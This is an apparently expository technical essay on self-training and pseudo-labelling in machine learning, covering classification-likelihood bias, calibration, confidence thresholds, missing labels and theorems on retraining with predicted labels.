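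Avoiding the bias adds the most random error where classes overlap most, which is also where argmax labels do the most damage. With a million unlabelled recordings, a 15-fold increase is tolerable. With a few hundred it may not be, and a biased method with less random error can then come closer to the truth.

### What the simulations found

Celeux and Govaert compared CML and mixture maximum likelihood in simulations in 1993. Earlier comparisons had usually assumed equal proportions for CML and unknown proportions for mixture maximum likelihood, so a difference in the results could have come from either the approach or the assumption about the proportions. They ran both approaches under both assumptions and found that the assumption affected the results more than the approach did, especially in small samples.

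In the 80/20 example, soft labels don't correct the error caused by wrongly fixing the proportions at one half. The fitted mixture is then symmetric about its own boundary, and a symmetric curve centred on the true boundary, 0.69, would fit badly because 84% of the data lie to the left of that point. EM therefore puts the boundary near the middle of the data, as C₁ does. CML with the correct proportions gets the boundary almost exactly right. Knowing the proportions thus helps more than using soft labels when locating the boundary, but not when estimating the means, which argmax labels distort in every case.

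Govaert and Nadif (1996) extended the comparison to binary data in *Comparison of the mixture and the classification maximum likelihood in cluster analysis*. Jollois later ran a related test on features with several categories. Each dataset had 300 examples, 50 in one class and 250 in the other, and 15 features. Each feature took the typical value for its class, except for a set rate of errors. EM and classification EM found the same classes at error rates of 15% and 30%. At 45%, where the classes overlap heavily, classification EM assigned some examples from the small class to the large one. Jollois calls this a known fault of the algorithm.

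The shift was small, though. The true share of the small class was 16.7%; EM estimated 15% and classification EM 14%. With one dataset at each error rate, a difference of about three examples is weak evidence by itself, but it is in the direction that the 80/20 calculation predicts for C₂.

Another of Jollois's simulations had the opposite result. It compared classification EM with k-modes, which assumes equal proportions and is the counterpart of k-means for categorical data. The classes differed in their typical values on only three of ten features, and the smaller one made up about a quarter of the 1,000 examples. K-modes put everything in one class every time, while classification EM with learned proportions remained accurate. K-modes probably failed because it represents a class by its most common values. Once enough of the majority has entered the smaller group, both groups have the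 same most common values, and no example is closer to one than to the other. The groups' means would still differ, which is why k-means finds two classes in the normal example, although they are the wrong ones. The opposite errors of C₁ and C₂ are therefore a result about normal classes and may not hold for other kinds of data.

Faria and Soromenho report the result most favorable to argmax labels. They simulated data scattered around two straight lines and compared EM, classification EM and stochastic EM on samples of 50, 100 and 500 points, with class proportions from 10/90 to 90/10. When the lines were parallel and four standard deviations apart, and the methods started from the true values, classification EM had the lowest mean squared error. This fits the calculation for Δ = 4, where the lasting bias is so small that random error dominates at these sample sizes.

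The advantage depended on the starting points, and when these were random, stochastic EM did best on the parallel lines. On crossing lines, which overlap near where they meet, classification EM had larger errors and more bias than EM or stochastic EM. Classification EM was always faster, typically needing about a third to a half as many rounds as EM on the parallel lines.

Jollois found very little difference between EM and classification EM on four real datasets with known classes. Both methods misplaced 13.1% of the members of the US Congress when sorting them into parties by their votes. The error rates for EM and classification EM were 4.8% and 5.0% on DNA sequences, 10.0% and 10.6% on mushrooms, and 22.4% and 22.7% on the passengers and crew of the Titanic. Every class made up at least 24% of its dataset.

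## Which premises of the result hold for a modern classifier

The minority class vanished in the 80/20 example because a model kept fitting normal curves to its own labels. Expecting the same from the neural networks that developers train on pseudo-labels today takes five premises:

1. The labels are argmax labels, not soft or sampled ones.
2. The classes overlap, so that some examples could belong to either.
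3. Training refits the labels and the parameters to each other.
4. The model describes the distribution of features within each class.
5. No anchor labels hold the model in place. These are trusted human labels that the model's own predictions cannot change.

| Premise | Image classifier that labels its own data | Language model or speech recogniser trained on another model's output |
|---|---|---|
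| Argmax labels | Often | Usually for classes and transcripts, seldom for free text |
| Overlapping classes | Depends on the task | Depends on the task |
| Mutual refitting | Yes | Usually not, as the labeller runs once |
| Features described within each class | No | Rarely |
| No anchor labels | Usually not, as human labels stay in the training set | Varies |

Argmax labels are common in image classification, although soft labels often work slightly better. *Enhancing Self-Training Methods* (Radhakrishnan, Davis and colleagues, 2023) compared the two on three image datasets. Argmax labels gave accuracies of 81.0%, 85.2% and 59.2%, and soft labels gave 81.2%, 86.9% and 62.2%. On the third dataset, which has 100 classes, both gave lower accuracy than the initial model, which scored 63.9%. Speech recognisers usually return the most probable transcript they can find, which is close to an argmax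 label, while chatbots usually sample their text.

A classifier can give uncertain predictions even when the classes barely overlap. Most photographs in a standard benchmark have one clear answer, and a model that gives uncertain predictions for them needs more training. Its wrong labels are a separate problem from the bias of CML, which arises even when the labeller's parameters are exactly right. Classes are more likely to overlap in medical images. *Learning from Uncertainty-Dependent Missing Labels for Semi-Supervised Classification* (Wang, Wu and McLachlan, 2026) analyses a dataset with videos of 76 bowel lesions. Seven endoscopists judged whether each lesion needed removing, and they were unanimous on only 35.

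Self-training differs from a single transfer of labels because the model is repeatedly refitted and used to relabel the data. Whisper large-v3 learned from transcripts that large-v2 had already produced, and its training did not change them. One pass of argmax labelling can reduce a class's share from 20% to 16%, but the share keeps falling only if labelling and refitting are repeated.

Anchor labels can keep the boundary from moving far if they have enough weight in the criterion. Loog writes the joint criterion with a separate log-likelihood term for the human-labelled examples, whose labels stay fixed during the search over labels. If a random tenth of the 80/20 population has true labels and classification EM relabels only the rest, starting from the true parameters, the boundary still moves from 0.69 to about 3.8, where almost no unlabelled example falls in class 2. With true labels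 for a fifth of the population, it stops at 1.08, and with true labels for half, it stops at 0.77.

Developers can also increase the weight of a few human labels. Radhakrishnan and colleagues put a chosen number of them in every training batch and make them count for half of the total loss, even on a dataset with 70 unlabelled images for each labelled one. In contrast, a 1966 procedure by Nagy and Shelton, which Loog describes, used the labelled data only to train the first classifier.

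The premise about features usually fails. An ordinary image classifier is discriminative, so it doesn't describe what the images in a class look like. A language model does describe text, but when it sorts documents into categories, it normally predicts the category from the text, although the guard model LLaDA-Guard is an exception.

### Logistic regression on argmax labels

Logistic regression is the simplest discriminative classifier, and the last layer of most neural classifiers has the same form. With one feature, it gives class 2 the probability

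P(class 2 | x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−w(x − c))),

where c is the decision boundary and the slope w sets how quickly the probability changes around it. For the 80/20 mixture with means of −1 and 1, the correct posterior has exactly this form, with w = 2 and c = 0.69.

Suppose a labeller with the correct posterior gives every example its argmax label. Examples above 0.69 get the label "class 2" and those below it get "class 1", so a single cut separates the labels perfectly. A student with c = 0.69 gets every label right at any positive slope, but a steeper slope always lowers the log loss, so no finite slope is best. As training continues, the boundary settles at 0.69 while the slope grows without limit, making the student more and more confident.

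At x = 0.27, the true probability of class 1 is 0.70. The student's estimate is 0.84 when its slope reaches 4 and 0.99 when its slope reaches 10. Its error rate is still 11%, the lowest possible, but its probabilities no longer match the true ones.

The student also underestimates the share of class 2. Its probabilities for that class add up to 16% of the population, the same share as in its training labels, instead of 20%. If the student labels the data for a second round, it produces the same labels again, so further rounds change nothing.

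The generative model moved its boundary, and eventually lost the class, because it could not reproduce its own labels. Cutting the population at 0.69 leaves two groups with a sharp edge between them, but two normal curves always overlap. The curves fitted to these groups therefore cross at a different point, which changes the labels, and the next fit moves the boundary again. If the generative model were flexible enough to describe both groups exactly, its boundary would not move. Normal curves were the correct family for the true classes, but the argmax labels produced groups that were not normal.

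*Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2020) makes the same point about linear classifiers in general. A classifier gets all of its own argmax labels right, so scaling up its weights can make the loss arbitrarily small without changing any prediction. Training on its own soft labels doesn't change its predictions either, because its current parameters already minimise the loss. The same argument applies to any network with enough capacity to fit its own labels, so further drift must have another cause.

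### Penalties that move the boundary

Regularisation is one such cause. Developers often add a penalty on large weights, which keeps the slope finite. Suppose the penalty holds the slope at 2, its true value, and leaves the intercept free. Logistic regression then sets the boundary so that the average predicted probability of class 2 equals the labelled share, 16%. Examples below the boundary still receive some probability of class 2, and they far outnumber those above it, so the boundary has to move right, to about 0.96, to bring the average down to 16%. The share of the population above the boundary is then 12%. A second round moves the boundary to 1.24 and cuts the share to 9%. Stopping training early can have a similar effect, since the slope has not had time to grow.

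Takahashi finds a related drift that does not depend on argmax labels. Here, a penalty shrinks the weights in every round but does not affect the intercept, while soft labels keep each model close to the last. The intercept therefore grows relative to the weights. For squared loss, the weights eventually vanish but the intercept does not, so the model assigns every example to the same class. When the classes are equally common, the intercept is not biased towards either class. The derivation uses the replica method from statistical physics, which is not fully rigorous, though its predictions agreed well with simulations.

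Developers sometimes want self-training to change the model. *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation* trained a network on upright handwritten digits, then adapted it to digits rotated a little further at each step, up to 60 degrees. With regularisation and argmax labels, it reached 83.8% accuracy on the most rotated digits. Without explicit regularisation it reached 45.8%, and with soft labels 44.1%, because in both cases training did too little to change the model.

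The paper shows that when the data stay the same, so there is nothing to adapt to, one round of regularised self-training can double the loss. It also shows that after T rounds the loss is at most T + 1 times its initial value. This bound applies to a loss that limits each example's contribution.

### Entropy minimisation and lost calibration

Entropy measures how uncertain a prediction is. Shannon entropy, the usual choice, is minus the sum of pᵢ log pᵢ over the class probabilities pᵢ. It is zero when one class has all the probability and greatest when all classes are equally likely. In 2004, Yves Grandvalet and Yoshua Bengio proposed training classifiers to have low entropy on unlabelled data. They reasoned that a good boundary between classes runs through a region with few examples, so few predictions have to be uncertain.

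Argmax self-training minimises a close relative. If a model's label for an example is its own most probable class, the log loss is

−log(largest class probability),

which information theorists call the min-entropy. The same quantity appears in CML, whose criterion C₂ is the mixture log-likelihood minus the total min-entropy. A discriminative classifier trained on its own argmax labels keeps only the min-entropy, so it loses the part that tied CML to the distribution of the features. Any sufficiently confident classifier makes the min-entropy small, including one that puts everything in a single class, so the starting point and the anchor labels have to rule out the bad solutions.

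In the 80/20 example, looking for a sparse region would not help find the correct boundary. The population's density has one peak and falls steadily from the middle of class 1, through the correct boundary, into the right-hand tail, so the region with the fewest examples is beyond class 2.

Min-entropy also acts more strongly than Shannon entropy on uncertain predictions. At a probability of 0.6, its pull on the log-odds is 0.40, against 0.10 for Shannon entropy. At 0.5, Shannon entropy has no pull, while min-entropy pushes the prediction towards whichever class the model outputs. *Do not trust what you trust* (Mishra, Murugesan and colleagues, 2024) argues that this reinforces early mistakes, which are then hard to undo.

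FixMatch and two of its successors, FlexMatch and FreeMatch, make two versions of each unlabelled image, one slightly altered and one heavily altered. They use the model's argmax label for the slightly altered version as the target for the heavily altered one. The loss is exactly the min-entropy only when the model predicts the same class for both versions. In experiments with these methods, the two predictions matched for more than 80% of the images in use after some training.

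The resulting overconfidence was large. With 200 labelled images from 100 classes, FixMatch had an error rate of 31.3% and an expected calibration error of 27.8 percentage points. If all of the calibration error was overconfidence, the model was about 96% confident on average and right 69% of the time. All three methods were more accurate but worse calibrated than a baseline trained only on the labelled images.

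Mishra and colleagues then added a penalty that limits how far the winning class's score can exceed the others. It cut FixMatch's calibration error to 21.6 points and its error rate to 27.6%, and it improved accuracy in 16 of 18 comparisons. Part of the overconfidence was therefore unnecessary for accuracy, though much of it remained. In the logistic example, a penalty of this kind gives the slope a finite best value, which may be why it helps. Both accuracy and calibration also improved in tests on a version of the dataset with unequal classes, although the logistic example suggests a risk in that case, because the limited slope let the boundary move.

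### Confidence thresholds

Many methods discard pseudo-labels whose confidence falls below a threshold, while others train on all of them. *On the Importance of Calibration in Semi-supervised Learning* (2022) contrasts the two approaches. The table shows how a threshold changes the 80/20 mixture when the labeller has the correct posterior.

| Minimum confidence | Examples kept | Kept labels that are wrong | Kept examples labelled class 2 |
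|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 11% | 16% |
| 90% | 64% | 2.8% | 7% |
| 95% | 50% | 1.6% | 5% |
| 99% | 22% | 0.4% | 2% |

A developer who checked only the accuracy of the kept labels would see a clear improvement, but the minority share falls from 16% to 7% at the 90% threshold. An example needs stronger evidence to get a confident label for the rarer class. Only 21% of class 2 lies above 1.79, the cutoff for a confident class 2 label, while 72% of class 1 lies below −0.41, the cutoff for a confident class 1 label. Selection accounts for most of this drop, since class 2 makes up 9% of the kept examples by their true labels. Argmax labelling then lowers that to 7%.

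How much this matters again depends on the student. Whether an example passes the threshold depends only on its features, so examples with the same x are either all kept or all dropped. With true or sampled labels, a logistic student could still learn the correct posterior from the examples that remain. A generative student would get the wrong proportions and curves.

With argmax labels, the threshold leaves a gap between −0.41 and 1.79, and any boundary inside it reproduces every label. Logistic regression without a penalty, trained for long enough, places the boundary in the middle of the gap, which here is 0.69. A penalised student would tend to place the boundary further right, because many more examples lie on the left.

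Overconfidence also weakens the filter. A student whose slope has grown to 10 assigns over 90% confidence to all but the 7% of examples nearest the boundary, so a threshold that removed 36% of the data in the first round removes very little in the next. Radhakrishnan and colleagues therefore recalibrate the labeller on human-labelled validation data, then filter with a threshold on the entropy of its predicted class probabilities.

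Some methods try to correct the class shares directly. FlexMatch and FreeMatch set a separate threshold for each class. Noisy Student, which Radhakrishnan and colleagues built on, repeats examples from classes with too few confident labels until every class has the same number. If the true shares are 80/20, this makes them 50/50, which is also wrong.

### Labels that annotators leave out

Human annotators also skip the cases they find difficult. Ahfock and McLachlan (2019), in *On missing label patterns in semi-supervised learning*, examined several real datasets and concluded that the missing labels were related to how hard the cases were to classify. If annotators skip examples near the decision boundary, the missing labels show roughly where that boundary is.

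*An Apparent Paradox* (Ahfock and McLachlan, 2019) studies two normal classes with the same spread, where the chance that a label is missing depends on the entropy of the example's posterior probabilities. Surprisingly, a classifier trained on the partly labelled data can then have a lower expected error rate than one trained on complete labels, provided that the statistician also models which labels are missing.

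Wang and colleagues express the gain in Fisher information, which measures how precisely a sample can determine a parameter:

information = complete labels − loss from missing labels + gain from the pattern of blanks.

The paper's example has two equally common classes with a separation of 1.2 and half the labels missing. The paper reports a threefold gain in information over leaving out the same number of labels at random. This is too high, because the paper puts the information lost by removing every label at 0.41, when complete labels contain only 0.25. The paper's formula gives a loss of about 0.14. With that correction, the information is 0.18 when labels are missing at random, and about 0.28 when they are missing by uncertainty and the pattern of missing labels is included. The gain is closer to 1.6 times, but the 0.28 still exceeds the 0.25 from complete labels.

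The pattern of missing labels cannot make a partly labelled dataset more informative than one that has every label and a record of which cases the annotators would have skipped. The pattern helps most when the classes overlap moderately and not too many labels are missing. According to *Informative missingness and its implications in semi-supervised learning* (Wu, Wang and McLachlan, 2025), it also helps most when labelled data are scarce, and using it requires a correct model of how the labels went missing.

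In a small practical test on the 76 bowel lesions, Wang and colleagues treated the 35 unanimous cases as labelled and the other 41 as unlabelled. With their best model of which labels were missing, the error rate was 13.25%, against 17.75% for a classifier trained on the true labels of all the training cases. These rates are averages over 200 random splits, but each split tested only seven or eight of the same 76 lesions. The pattern of missing labels also reflected the judgements of seven doctors, which the comparison classifier was not given.

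Keeping only the unanimous cases distorts the class proportions in the same way a confidence threshold does. Only 4 of the 35 unanimous cases (11%) were lesions that did not need removal, compared with 21 of all 76 cases (28%). A developer who kept only the unanimous cases and ignored how they were chosen would badly underestimate how common the rarer class is.

Wu and colleagues interpret entropy minimisation and pseudo-labelling as rough versions of this approach, since both treat uncertain examples differently from clear ones. The comparison is limited because whether an annotator leaves a label blank depends on their knowledge of the case, which the model may lack. When a model discards its own uncertain labels, the blanks depend only on the features and the model's current parameters, so modelling them adds no new information about the true boundary.

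## When self-training removes label errors and when class imbalance stops it

Several published theorems seem to contradict the inconsistency result. They show that a classifier retrained on its own argmax labels can approach the lowest possible error rate, or make fewer errors than the labels it first learned from. The oldest, McLachlan's from 1975, concerns the same normal mixture and almost the same algorithm as the CML calculations above.

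### Equal classes and a shrinking error

McLachlan assumed two normally distributed classes with the same spread, known to be equally common. He started with a few correctly labelled examples from each class and let the number of unlabelled examples grow without limit. The labelled share of the data then shrinks to zero, so the labelled examples affect the result only by setting the first boundary.

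With one feature, the only possible fault in the boundary is that it lies too far to one side. McLachlan and Ahfock give the factor by which each round multiplies a small displacement:

h₁ = φ(Δ/2) × [4φ(Δ/2) + Δ(1 − 2Φ(−Δ/2))]

Here φ is the standard normal density and Φ(−Δ/2) is the area under the normal curve to the left of −Δ/2. The first factor, φ(Δ/2), is the density of the population at the correct boundary, which is 0.242 when the separation Δ is 2. The bracket is the distance between the two estimated means, which argmax labels increase from 2 to 2.33, so the product is 0.56.

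With several features, the boundary can also tilt. Each round multiplies a small tilt by a second factor:

h₂ = φ(Δ/2)² (4 + Δ²) / h₁

Both factors are always below 1. The excess error depends on the square of the displacement or tilt, so it shrinks by the squares of these factors.

| Separation Δ | h₁ | h₂ | Excess error from displacement left after one round | Excess error from tilt left after one round |
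|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.98 | 40% | 97% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.83 | 32% | 69% |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.54 | 16% | 29% |
| 4 | 0.22 | 0.27 | 5% | 7% |

With ten features, a separation of 2 and 100 labelled examples from each class, the first classifier makes about 1.15 percentage points more errors than the best possible one, and tilt causes nearly all of this excess. The excess falls to about 0.17 points after five rounds and about 0.03 after ten. Progress is much slower when the classes overlap more. At a separation of 1, halving the excess from tilt takes about 20 rounds.

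If the proportions are in fact unequal, the same procedure converges to the wrong boundary, as C₁ did in the earlier calculations.

### Symmetric classes and a fixed midpoint

McLachlan's model is generative, but Frei, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Self-training Converts Weak Learners to Strong Learners in Mixture Models*, proved a similar result for a discriminative classifier. Logistic regression trained on its own argmax labels normally keeps its boundary and becomes more confident. Their algorithm prevents this by rescaling the weights to a fixed length after every step, so training can lower the loss only by turning the boundary.

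The theorem covers two equally common classes whose means lie on opposite sides of the origin at the same distance. Around its mean, each class has the same single-peaked distribution in every direction, such as a normal distribution. The classifier has no intercept, so its boundary always passes through the origin, halfway between the means.

For each new batch of unlabelled examples, the algorithm assigns argmax labels and takes one small step to reduce the loss. The loss is lower when examples are farther from the boundary. In this population, their average distance from the boundary is greatest when it is perpendicular to the line joining the means, which is the correct position. With normal classes and unlimited data, the boundary of any initial classifier that beats chance would therefore rotate towards the correct position.

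The theorem for finite data requires the first classifier's error rate to be below a constant, which is at most 0.16% for normal classes. No classifier can reach that unless the classes are at least about 5.9 standard deviations apart. The argument for unlimited data works at any separation, so the constant is probably this small because the proof is so general.

Frei and colleagues also show that the method needs little labelled data. To get within ε of the lowest possible error rate with d features, it needs unlabelled examples roughly in proportion to d/ε². If the classes are far enough apart, the number of labelled examples depends only on d, so halving ε takes about four times as many unlabelled examples but no more human labels.

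The algorithm's success depends largely on leaving out the intercept, which fixes the boundary at the midpoint between the classes. With an intercept, the boundary could also shift sideways. At a separation of 2 or less, a balanced normal mixture has a single peak at the midpoint, exactly where the correct boundary lies. Shifting the boundary either way would move it to where there are fewer points and lower the loss, so training would push it away from the correct position. Fixing the boundary at the midpoint prevents this, but it relies on the classes being equally common.

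### Averaging out random label errors

In some applications every example has a label, but many of the labels are wrong. In *Retraining with Predicted Hard Labels Provably Increases Model Accuracy*, Das, Dhillon and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model trained on such labels improves if developers retrain it on its own argmax predictions instead. They assumed that each label flips with the same probability p, regardless of the example's features.

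The theory uses a simple classifier. It codes the two classes as +1 and −1, multiplies each example's features by its label, and averages the results. The average is a direction in feature space, and the classifier predicts a new example's class from which way the example points along it.

Suppose 40% of the labels are flipped. The correct 60% pull the average towards the right direction and the other 40% pull it the opposite way, leaving 20% of the full signal. The random noise in the average shrinks as examples accumulate, so with enough data the direction can be accurate enough for the model's predictions to be right more often than the labels it learned from. If only 30% of the predictions are wrong, a second average that uses them as labels retains 40% of the signal, with about the same random noise.

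Das and colleagues prove that retraining improves accuracy when p is close enough to one half and the number of examples is between d/(1 − 2p)² and d²/(1 − 2p)², ignoring constants and a logarithm, where d is the number of features. With fewer examples, the first model is no better than its training labels. The upper limit may come from the method of proof. The theorem also assumes a gap between the classes, so a labeller with the right boundary would give every example its true label, and the bias of CML would not arise.

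The separation between classes also matters in practice. In one illustration with widely separated classes, retraining raised test accuracy from 89% to 97.67%. With the same amount of label noise but less separation, retraining did not improve accuracy.

Das and colleagues tested retraining on datasets to which a privacy method had added random label errors, so that nobody could infer a person's true label from the trained model. The table gives results for two collections of small photographs, one with 10 classes and the other with 100. The last column shows results from retraining only on the examples where the model's prediction matched the given label.

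| Dataset and noise | Given labels correct | Predicted labels correct | Test accuracy, first model | Retrained on all predictions | Retrained where both agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 classes, high | 32.6% | 59.3% | 57.8% | 60.1% | 63.8% |
| 10 classes, low | 76.7% | 89.3% | 85.2% | 86.7% | 87.7% |
| 100 classes, high | 22.4% | 24.9% | 23.5% | 24.4% | 30.0% |
| 100 classes, low | 68.1% | 66.5% | 55.8% | 57.0% | 59.5% |

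In the third row, the two labels agreed on only about 11% of the examples, but 76% of the agreed labels were correct. In the last row, retraining on the predictions helped even though they were slightly less accurate than the given labels. The simple account of averaging doesn't explain that gain. Both datasets contain equal numbers of each class, so these tests don't show how imbalance affects retraining.

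An AI labeller's mistakes usually don't cancel out with more data. If it gives the wrong argmax label to one example, it gives the same wrong label to every other example with the same features, so those errors all shift the average in the same direction.

### Combining given and predicted labels

Retraining on predictions alone discards any information left in the given labels. *Self-Boost via Optimal Retraining* (Javanmard, Das and colleagues, 2025) derives the best way to combine the predictions with the given labels. It analyses overlapping, normally distributed classes with randomly flipped labels, in the limit where the numbers of features and examples grow together.

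Reusing the same examples in every round makes the analysis difficult, because the model's predictions already depend on the data it will learn from next. Javanmard and colleagues use approximate message passing, a family of algorithms that subtract a correction for this dependence in each round. The procedure then behaves as if every round had fresh data, and a short formula gives its error rate.

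The table applies that formula to retraining on argmax predictions alone, with ten examples for every feature.

| Separation Δ | Given labels wrong | First model's error | After one round | After many rounds | Trained on true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40% | 29.6% | 21.5% | 18.6% | 17.0% |
| 2 | 10% | 17.6% | 18.4% | 18.6% | 17.0% |
| 1 | 40% | 44.0% | 46.3% | 50% | 33.6% |
| 1 | 10% | 34.7% | 41.4% | 50% | 33.6% |

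At a separation of 2, the process ends at 18.6% error wherever it starts. Retraining therefore helps a model whose labels were poor and slightly harms one whose labels were good. At a separation of 1, the predictions contain so many errors that each round loses more signal than it recovers, and the classifier ends up no better than chance. Avoiding this would take about 25 examples per feature.

The best training target turns out to be a soft label. It is the probability of each class given both the model's score and the given label. In terms of log-odds, it adds three pieces of evidence:

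log-odds of class 1 = log(π₁/π₂) ± log((1 − p)/p) + evidence from the model's score

The middle term takes a plus sign if the given label is class 1 and a minus sign if it is class 2. Suppose the classes are split 80/20, 40% of labels have flipped, and the score of an example labelled "class 2" favours neither class. The formula gives the example a 27% probability of belonging to class 2. An argmax label would discard that probability. In the first row of the table, the best combination has an error of about 20% after one round and about 18% after many.

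If the first model learned from the given labels in the way Javanmard and colleagues describe, retraining with the best combination of its predictions and those labels cannot make it worse. One possible combination ignores the predictions and uses only the given labels, which would reproduce the first model, so the best combination does at least as well. This contradicts their remark that even the best combination can make a good model worse. Retraining on predictions alone can make a good model worse, as the second row shows.

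For real images, the soft labels were calculated from two normal curves fitted to the model's scores. With 45% of labels flipped, a classifier for two noodle soups, pho and ramen, started at 58.1% accuracy. Ten rounds of retraining raised it to 62.6% with predictions alone, 64.9% with only the examples whose predicted and given labels agreed, and 76.6% with the combined soft labels. On chest X-rays, accuracy rose from 64.6% to 68.1%, 70.0% and 71.4%, respectively. After one round, the soft labels were the weakest of the three methods on both datasets. Each figure is an average of only three runs, and the 76.6% has a standard deviation of 6 points.

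The formula for the best combination allows for unequal class proportions, but the classifier in the theory has no intercept. With an 80/20 population and a separation of 2, a boundary fixed at the midpoint misclassifies at least 16% of examples, compared with 11% for a correctly placed one.

### How imbalance disturbs the intercept

A classifier needs an intercept to place its boundary away from the midpoint, but having one exposes it to the drift that Takahashi found when a penalty shrinks only the weights. Takahashi analysed a linear classifier on two overlapping, normally distributed classes. Only the first model trains on labelled data. Each later round labels a fresh batch of unlabelled examples and trains on those labels alone.

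When the classes are equally common, many rounds of small updates with soft labels bring the classifier close to one trained on the same number of true labels. When the classes are imbalanced, the direction of the weights still improves, but the intercept drifts. Both effects are easy to follow with squared loss.

The penalty shrinks the weights least in the directions where the data vary most. The difference between the class means adds variation along the line joining them, so the useful part of the weights shrinks more slowly than the noise in other directions, and the boundary gradually turns toward the correct orientation. Unequal class proportions slow this down because they reduce the added variation. In an 80/20 population, it is 64% of its value in a balanced one.

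The intercept changes because each fit preserves the average score of the data. In an 80/20 population, most examples belong to class 1, so the average score leans towards that class. As the weights shrink, they account for less of this average and the intercept accounts for more. With equal proportions, the two classes' contributions to the average cancel, so the intercept does not change.

The table applies Takahashi's formulas to an 80/20 population with a separation of 2. The first classifier points 45 degrees away from the correct direction and has the best intercept for that direction. The penalty is very small, so the changes are gradual.

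| Useful part of the weights, relative to the start | Angle from the correct direction | Error rate | Error rate with the best intercept for that direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 45° | 15.8% | 15.8% |
| 78% | 40° | 16.3% | 15.0% |
| 61% | 36° | 18.4% | 14.2% |
| 37% | 28° | 20.0% | 13.0% |

In the last row, the classifier puts almost everything in class 1 and misclassifies all of class 2. Its direction is much better than at the start, and correcting only the intercept would cut its error rate from 20% to 13%.

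Takahashi could reduce the damage by making the penalty very small, but this left less time for the direction to improve. Even with the best settings and class proportions of 49.5/50.5, self-training never quite matched training on true labels.

Self-distillation has the same difficulty. In this technique, a model learns from given labels, and a new model of the same design then learns from the first model's predictions on the same examples. *The Effect of Optimal Self-Distillation in Noisy Gaussian Mixture Model* (Takanami, Takahashi and Sakata, 2025) analyses repeated self-distillation for overlapping classes with random label errors.

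They first examined equally common classes about 2.8 standard deviations apart, with 40% of the labels flipped. With ten or more examples per feature, three stages of self-distillation brought the error close to that of a model trained on correct labels. With fewer than about 0.2 examples per feature, even ten stages helped little. The gain was largest between these two ranges, where the first model was good enough to correct many labels but still had room to improve.

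Argmax labels were nearly as useful as soft ones in much of this analysis. When the given labels were all correct, one stage of self-distillation reduced the error by less than 0.4 percentage points, so the extra information in soft labels helped little. Most of the benefit of self-distillation came from correcting random label errors. In a test on photographs of cats and dogs with 40% of the labels flipped, the gain was about 5% for medium-sized training sets and almost nothing for large ones.

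Takanami and colleagues then changed the class proportions to 40/60, with a separation of 2, ten examples per feature and 40% of the labels flipped. Over four stages the direction improved, but the intercept, relative to the weights, moved further from its best value. No single penalty suited both the direction and the intercept, because a strong one helped the direction by suppressing noise but also shrank the weights, which made the intercept too influential.

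### Freezing the intercept and sharpening the labels

Both papers propose to stop training the intercept early. Takanami and colleagues keep the first model's intercept and adjust only the weights in later stages. In the 40/60 example, this brought both the direction of the weights and the relative size of the intercept close to their best values.

The first intercept can be accurate even when 40% of the labels are wrong, because the flips affect both classes equally. The two labels are still equally likely at exactly the feature value where the two true classes are, so a model that fits the noisy labels well can have the right boundary. The label counts still give the wrong class shares, because the flips turn a 40/60 split into 48/52.

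The intercept doesn't need to be perfect either. For an 80/20 population with one feature and a separation of 2, moving the boundary 0.3 standard deviations to the right of its best position raises the error only from 11.2% to 11.8%. It is more serious if the labelled sample has different class proportions from the population. Developers often collect equal numbers of examples from each class. A first model trained on such a sample would put the boundary at the midpoint, and freezing it there would keep the error at 16%.

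Freezing the intercept is not enough over many rounds, because the weights keep shrinking and even a constant intercept grows relative to them. Takahashi therefore also moves gradually from soft labels towards argmax labels. In round t, the method multiplies the model's log-odds by 1 + a·t, where a is a small positive number, before turning them into labels. If a is 0.1, a probability of 0.70 becomes a label of 0.84 in round 10 and 0.99 in round 40.

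The early labels are soft, so each update is small and the direction can improve with little added noise. The later, sharper labels push the scores away from zero, which offsets how much the weights shrink. With both remedies, the calculated error came close to that of training on true labels, even when the classes were split 80/20.

When only a few rounds are possible, Takahashi finds that nearly hard labels work better from the start. Keeping only confident labels also helps, especially if the first classifier is poor. In that case the model has to change a lot in each round, and soft labels would keep it too close to the previous model.

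The calculations use the penalty and rate of sharpening that minimize true error. A developer would have to estimate that error on trusted human labels, so the remedies still require such labels. The remedies have also been worked out only for linear classifiers.

### When argmax assignment recovers the parameters

The positive results mostly concern the decision boundary, so they do not contradict Bryant and Williamson's theorem, which concerns the estimated parameters. The table lists the conditions under which each result holds.

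| Result | What improves or becomes correct | Class proportions | Overlap between classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| McLachlan, 1975 | Boundary | Equal and known | Any amount |
| Frei and colleagues | Direction of the boundary | Equal | Very little, under the theorem's constant |
| Das and colleagues | Direction of the boundary | Any, with the midpoint fixed | None |
| Takahashi, with both remedies | Boundary, nearly | Equal or unequal | Moderate |
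| Langevin | Means, spreads and class shares | Any | Vanishes as features are added |

Only Langevin recovers the parameters, and does so by removing the overlap between classes. The method maximises C₁, the classification likelihood without the class proportions. The estimates become consistent if the share of misclassified examples tends to zero, and are identical to those from a fully labelled sample if no example is misclassified.

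Adding features can reduce the overlap between classes, but adding examples does not. Suppose each feature separates two equally common classes by half a standard deviation, and the features are independent within each class. The total separation, in standard deviations, is then half the square root of the number of features, which is 2 with 16 features, 4 with 64, and 6 with 144. At a separation of 6, argmax labels are almost always right and their bias is negligible.

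Langevin assigns examples by Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an example is from a class mean while allowing for each feature's spread and the correlations between features. Under Langevin's assumptions, the chance of misclassifying an example falls at least as fast as one over the number of features. The classes must continue to differ as features are added, so adding irrelevant measurements would not help. Each class also needs more examples than there are features, or its correlations cannot be estimated well enough to calculate the distance.

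When these conditions hold, argmax assignment can outperform mixture maximum likelihood in samples of realistic size. Outliers can distort the mixture estimates in such samples, but assigning an outlier entirely to one class prevents this if its other features make its class clear.

Langevin tested the method on administrative records of individual healthcare spending. Its prediction error on new data was 17.6% lower than EM's best result and 56.6% lower than a single-group model's. The true groups in these records are unknown, so we can't tell directly from this comparison whether the estimated parameters were less biased. In simulations with known groups, the method generally had less bias and lower mean squared error than EM when misclassification was rare. With fewer features or more overlap, misclassification became more common, and neither method was consistently better.

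## What happens when each model generation labels data for the next

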